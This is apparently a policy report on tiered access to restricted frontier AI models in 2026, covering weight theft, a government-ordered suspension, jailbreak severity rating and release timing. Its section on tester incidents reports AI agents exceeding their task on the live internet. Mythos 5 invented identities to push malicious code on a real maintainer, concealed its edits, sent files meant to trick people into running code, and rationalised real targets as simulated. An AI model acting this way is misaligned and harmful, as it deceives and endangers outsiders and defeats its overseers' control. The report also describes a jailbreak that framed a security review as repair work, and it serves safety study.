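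Publishing a patch also carries some risk, because attackers with a strong enough model could work backwards from it to an exploit, as Mythos 5 often did on ExploitBench. Customers who delay updates are therefore in more danger than they used to be.

This kind of leak is likely to surface as an attack somewhere else. Investigators may find the exploit, but the code doesn't normally reveal which model, if any, wrote it. The developer could search its stored conversations for matching code. But Anthropic normally keeps conversations for only 30 days unless it has flagged a violation, so the evidence may be gone if the thief waits two months.

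### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers and account checks, and with enough computing power could also retrain it to remove its refusals. Anyone who stole Anthropic's helpful-only version would not need to retrain it.

Anthropic acknowledges in the June system card that a determined, well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biology capabilities without safeguards. The model's cyber capabilities are in the same weights, so stealing the weights would expose both.

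Anthropic does not think such states are prioritizing these attempts, or that the risk of access is higher than for other models already on the market. It says its protections against this threat are still under development, and it promised more detail in a later risk report. It considers the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons low but very uncertain, and higher than for any of its earlier models.

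The comparison with other models is less reassuring than it sounds because, if two models are equally easy to steal, stealing the more capable one does more harm, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained. The statement about states' priorities could also go out of date quickly, since publicity about a model's abilities gives states a reason to want it.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic kept the security controls it already used for earlier models under ASL-3, its third safety level. Its listed protections against chemical and biological misuse also include threat intelligence, a bug bounty and access controls for classifier exemptions. Most of these control what users can do through Anthropic's service, so they do nothing against someone who has already copied the weights.

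AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of a single source, reports that researchers at a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems. They reached some data in its sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

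Anthropic also said that the researchers did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations. A company can reasonably protect its weights much better than its meeting notes, so this case is little evidence of how hard the weights are to steal. But an attacker can learn from internal messages who has access to what, which would help in planning a second attempt.

The weights of a leading model are large, so copying them means moving an unusual amount of data. A developer can cap how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights and set an alarm for unusual transfers. An attacker who copies the weights slowly, or bribes an employee to carry them out, may not trigger the alarm. The developer might then first learn of the theft when a suspiciously similar model appears elsewhere, but a government that stole the weights for its own use would have no reason to reveal its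 copy.

### When the model causes the harm

Testers get the least restricted access, and in July 2026 this led to attacks on real people. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards, was running AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps. Their task was to break into simulated networks. *Incident Report* (2026), published by the institute, says that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

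The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted outside its task on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

Those rates don't show how often the models would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

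In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages designed to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute has found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

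The institute thinks several conditions contributed. Errors in some of the task instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though agents also went out of scope when their instructions were correct. Nobody had told them not to attack people on the internet, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The agent also persisted at a difficult goal and used deception to pursue it, without being told to deceive.

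The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it on 28 July by flagging data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models, then reviewed the other runs, notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reported that the institute had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests.

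The response was fast once the alarm went off, but the alarm came up to three days late. The institute now plans to monitor tests as they run so it can block an action as it happens. It will require a specific reason for giving agents internet access and will check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, notes that both developers published their own accounts. In its account, Anthropic stressed that the testers had removed the models' normal safeguards.

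But removing the safeguards does not fully explain the behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for the institute in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was especially clear in Mythos 5.

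This makes it less convincing to defend such incidents, as is common, by pointing out that the agent wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. It might have behaved just as badly if it had concluded otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a test. Those justifications could also mislead a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, so the monitor should also check where the agent is sending traffic.

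The developers had similar accidents in tests that were supposed to be offline. During one OpenAI test, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic began checking its own records. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber test runs and found three in which a Claude model gained access to real organisations. The tests took place in an environment from Irregular, a private testing firm. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a setup error gave it a connection.

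Of the three models, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation. A newer research model worked out that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic thinks it had still gone too far. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the incidents included access to a production database, a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a scan of about 9,000 targets.

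Three runs in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, but most of those runs may have had no internet connection, in which case the model could not have attacked anyone. The press accounts don't give the more useful figure, the share of runs with an open connection in which the model attacked a real system. Anthropic identified the intrusions only when it went back through its records, so nobody had properly caught them when they happened.

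On 4 August, OpenAI said its models had also reached the public internet through an error in Irregular's testing environment. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that some of the attempts testers disclosed that day had succeeded in compromising outside systems. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that Anthropic found a fourth case of its own in September.

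These incidents matter for trusted tiers because approved customers also use models with the cyber blocks off. In the public tier, the classifiers would probably interrupt an agent that started attacking a stranger's server, even if its user hadn't asked for the attack. Lifting the blocks for a vetted customer also removes this protection, and checking the customer's identity can't replace it.

The AI Security Institute says there is no clear sign of such behaviour outside testing, and the configurations it tested are not on sale. But it warns that agents may cause harm in "privileged-access" settings by going beyond what their operators authorised. If the engineer runs an agent against her test machine, she should give it a network connection to that machine and nothing else. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to limit outgoing traffic, which restricts what an agent can reach as well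 as helping to prevent theft.

### What is known about misuse

So far, there is no public evidence that anyone has used a restricted tier of an Anthropic or OpenAI model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The documented attacks by models with their cyber blocks off happened during tests, when agents attacked outsiders without any human telling them to. In the one reported case of unauthorized access to a restricted model, the people involved say they used it harmlessly.

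This record is encouraging but weak evidence, because much of the misuse that matters would be hard to see. Suppose five approved users have misused a model, and each case had a 20% chance of becoming public. There would be a 33% chance that none had become public. These numbers are invented, but the chance of discovery could well be that low. An exploit doesn't show which model helped write it, the developers hold most of the records, and publishing a case would embarrass the company that approved the user.

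Developers could make the record more informative without naming anyone. They could publish how many accounts each programme has admitted and suspended, why accounts were suspended, and how long each problem went unnoticed. They should include vendors' and testers' accounts, since the known failures began with those. The UK institute published a detailed report one week after discovering its own incident, and the report described mistakes in the institute's setup. Anthropic has apparently published no comparable account of how outsiders reached Mythos Preview.

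## Changing the tiers after release

A developer that hosts its own model can loosen, tighten or close a tier at any time. Anthropic had to close both tiers of its newest model three days after launch.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's cyber guardrails and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's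 Fable* (2026).

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

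Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when the model became unavailable. His script sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute until 9:59 p.m., when the API returned an error with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. The error broke any software that couldn't handle it, but at least customers knew that something had changed.

The order closed both tiers, although the bypass affected only the public one. Glasswing partners already had Mythos 5 with its cyber blocks off, so they had nothing to bypass. But the two versions share weights, and people didn't always distinguish them. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, for example, describes Amazon's finding as a jailbreak of Mythos 5. A developer that runs two tiers on one model should expect a problem in the public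 tier to affect the restricted one.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Restoring the less guarded version first made sense because the government could review a list of its users, which it couldn't do for a public product.

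The law firm considers the order new because the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Withdrawing the controls did not settle whether the department has the power to impose them.

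Customers can prepare for another shutdown by identifying which of their systems call the affected model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recommends checking model aliases, routing and fallback rules, because software that automatically adopts the newest model may use it without anyone choosing to. The firm also warns that a substitute model may need its own review, which is easier to do before an emergency.

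### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

Amazon has said very little in public. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that Amazon doesn't discuss those conversations. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the researchers' paper, gives the most detailed technical account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

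Moussouris calls this normal defensive work and thinks Anthropic can't block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped renegotiate earlier export controls on security tools, so she knows the subject well. But Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and she was campaigning against the order.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the results as a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may have been one of the test scripts Moussouris describes. A script that proves a repair works often has to trigger the flaw in the unrepaired program, which is a weakness in any rule that allows repairs but forbids exploits.

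Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Officials were not persuaded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports. This conflicts with the Anthropic source's account of a sudden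 90-minute deadline, though the company may have talked with officials for hours without learning exactly what worried them.

Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while Sacks judged it by the power of the model behind the guardrail. Anthropic has the better evidence on the results, because it named the models that could match them and officials have not publicly given an example of something only Fable 5 could do. But the researchers used known and planted flaws, which weaker models could be expected to find. Their results don't show what the same approach would have produced on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic doesn't mention a test of that in its account, and such a test would have addressed the officials' concern more directly.

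The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Semafor reported a separate suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this when they discussed the bypass, and Sacks denied that Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government played a part. If the reports are right, better evidence about the bypass might not have been enough to prevent the shutdown.

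### The replacement classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a different way of disguising the request.

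Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws, so the classifier does little to keep attackers from getting the results in the Amazon report. It may be more useful against attempts to find harder flaws in the same way, but Anthropic gives no figures for that.

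Anthropic says the US government testers who agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" had tried both the old and new ones, so their praise doesn't explain why the government needed the change. It is unclear what persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick referred only to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

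In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the change mainly hurts organisations that will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other American developers to adopt oversensitive guardrails to avoid similar orders. OpenAI became more cautious about access, giving GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that the Fable order had frightened the company. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release.

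A developer can't train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, but it can prepare an emergency setting in advance, such as a stricter threshold or a switch that sends all security work to a weaker model. Either would annoy many users for a few days but leave the rest of the product running. An official might still insist on a full shutdown, but the developer could offer more than a promise to investigate.

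Anthropic has since promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak. It said it was forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it opened a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks is open, while its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones is restricted. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Some secrecy makes sense for a jailbreak that could help someone make a pathogen, but researchers who find one still need an easy way to report it.

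Anyone who tests or buys Fable 5 should also record the date, because its blocks have changed while its name has stayed the same. Its cyber blocks were stricter on 1 July than on 12 June, and its biology blocks became looser in August. A test from launch week may therefore not show what the model refused two months later.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

During the dispute, companies and governments had no shared way to rate a jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with its Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

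| Criterion | What raises the score | How the Amazon bypass might score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, but high if it opens up Mythos-level skills |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Attackers need little effort or skill with AI models to turn the technique into an attack | Fairly low, because the researchers did several steps by hand |
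| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High now, since the press has described it |

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass is therefore informational. On Sacks' view, it could rate much higher, because the technique is now easy to find and worked more than once. The scale clarifies the disagreement but can't settle it until someone tests the bypass on harder code.

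The total is a minimum, and raters may raise it if, for instance, the jailbreak produces one extremely dangerous result or the developer can't fix it soon. Moussouris' claim that nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour would be a reason to raise the total, while Anthropic's 99% figure is evidence against doing so.

The capability gain from a jailbreak also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. Discovering it that way today would score zero, because every scanner can detect it.

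The rule about zero gain is sensible, because a jailbreak matters little if an attacker can get the same help without it. But Anthropic wrote the rule after an incident in which the company was arguing that the gain was zero, which is a reason for caution. The bigger problem is that developers usually run the comparison with other models themselves. An outside tester should run it instead and include tasks hard enough to reveal a difference between the models.

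The industry is still working on a common scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released the first version of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to help developers decide which weaknesses need attention. It has nearly the same four criteria, each scored from zero to three. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Neither article mentions a government that has agreed to use it, so officials could still reject a company's rating, as they rejected Anthropic's argument in June.

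### What should move a capability to the public tier

The same comparison can help a developer decide when to lift a block. If a jailbreak that unlocks a skill would score zero on capability gain, blocking that skill offers little protection. The changes of 2026 relied on several other kinds of evidence, and not all of them gave the public a new capability:

| Change | What the public gained | Developer's main grounds | Evidence still missing |
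|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5, 9 June | A Mythos-class model with cyber and biology blocks | The new safeguards held up in tests | How well they hold up against real attackers over time |
| Narrower biology blocks, 7 August | Health, education and some clinical help | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | How many harmful requests the new classifier misses |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Searches for flaws in source code | Flaw-finding helps defenders | Whether it finds flaws that other public models can't |
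| Wider access to Astra's cyber skills, September to November | No new cyber skills | OpenAI vets the users who get them | How often approved users misuse them |

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it warned that the fallout "could be severe", according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after Mythos Preview because it had built better guardrails, not because it had concluded that the withheld skills were safe. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those guardrails. The right evidence for a release that relies on guardrails is a serious attempt to break them.

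Some independent evidence came in July from FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. It ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, using combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5. Finding one cost about $278 on Gemini and $58 on Grok, while more than $14,200 of searching found none on the other two.

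FAR.AI describes these attacks as basic, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5 can withstand experts who invent new ones. But it does help developers judge capability gain. An attacker who can spend $300 can choose a rival's model with weaker guardrails, so developers should compare a withheld skill with what jailbroken rival models can do, as well as with what public models will do without a jailbreak.

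For biology, the decision depended on whether the classifier could separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described the harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now, for instance, explain lab results and symptoms and give clinicians more help.

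Anthropic says the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how often. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from better accuracy and how much from letting more of that research through. A classifier that blocked 85% fewer requests at random would produce the same figure. The expert review makes that unlikely, but when Anthropic loosens a block, it should publish how often the classifier blocks acceptable requests and how often it misses ones it should block.

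Professional research remained restricted, even in Fable 5.1. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request for help with that kind of work can look like one for help with a poison.

Public test results are also a reason not to loosen the biology blocks much further yet. In December, Gray Swan, which has tested safeguards for Anthropic, launched a public tracker of AI risks. The tests showed that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and has full control over the findings. The finding covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show how much Fable's safeguards weaken.

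Fable 5.1 is the clearest case of a withheld capability reaching the public. Anthropic opened flaw-finding to everyone but kept exploit development blocked. The choice follows from the company's earlier argument that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. That argument is stronger for code whose owners fix it quickly than for old equipment that nobody updates, where attackers gain more from the flaws.

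The government shut down Fable 5 over a bypass that mainly let the model find software flaws. Eighty-one days later, Anthropic allowed the public to ask a more capable model to find such flaws. This suggests that the company never considered flaw-finding the main danger. It doesn't prove that the shutdown was a mistake, because the bypass also produced an exploit demonstration, and Anthropic had tested its newer safeguards further by the time it allowed these requests.

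For Astra, OpenAI instead expanded the group of vetted defenders offered the cyber skills it withheld from the public. Expanding access this way depends on evidence about users, such as how many accounts OpenAI suspends and how soon it notices misuse. By December OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the tracker results reported by iAfrica don't show whether it refuses fewer security requests.

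Evidence may not be enough to change a tier if the government wants to be involved in the decision. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos' level would first have to go through the administration, to make sure the government's own systems could withstand it. That concern is reasonable, but developers and customers can't plan for it unless officials explain how they will judge when those systems are ready.

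### How much time withholding buys

The UK AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), put two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. If that gap applied to each of the restricted models, downloadable ones would catch up at about these times:

| Model | Release | Downloadable models catch up |
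|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |

These dates are rough. The gap could be longer for exploit writing than for simpler tasks, and it could shrink if open-weight developers get better at distilling leading models. The dates also depend on each model having been at the frontier when it was released. Still, they show that the 63 days before Fable 5 used up about a third to half of the likely lead.

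That time is valuable only if defenders use it to repair flaws. If a partner finds a flaw in April and its customers install the repair in June, an attacker who gets a similar model in August is too late to exploit that flaw against them. If nobody repairs the flaw, withholding the model has only postponed the attack. Developers should therefore track how many flaws their partners find and how many of those have been fixed.

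By December 2026, Mythos Preview's estimated lead over downloadable models had run out. Anthropic could check this by running its June exploit tests on the best downloadable models. If they match Mythos Preview, blocking exploits at that level mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. If they are far behind, the block still delays attackers.

Even if downloadable models had caught up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic couldn't simply remove the exploit block from its newest public model. That model is more capable than Mythos Preview, so it would give attackers more help than the models they could download. A classifier also can't easily allow ordinary exploits while blocking exceptional ones, as Anthropic found when it tried to separate easy flaws from hard ones. Loosening the blocks on an older model whose skills are no longer unusual would be safer. The engineer might then get her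 exploit from last year's model without applying to any programme.

When a developer first withholds a skill, it should set a date for this comparison. Four months is a sensible interval for cyber because it is the short end of the institute's estimate. The developer should also decide in advance what would make it restore the block, such as a sudden rise in attacks that use the skill. It can restore the block on a hosted model within hours.

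This timetable doesn't apply to biology. The institute's estimate covers only cyber tasks, and nobody can patch a released pathogen. A downloadable model that matched Mythos 5 in biology would make Anthropic's block less effective, but removing the block would add a second source of dangerous help, which could still increase the number of people who get it. Developers therefore need stronger evidence before they let public models help with dual-use biology, even after other models match theirs.
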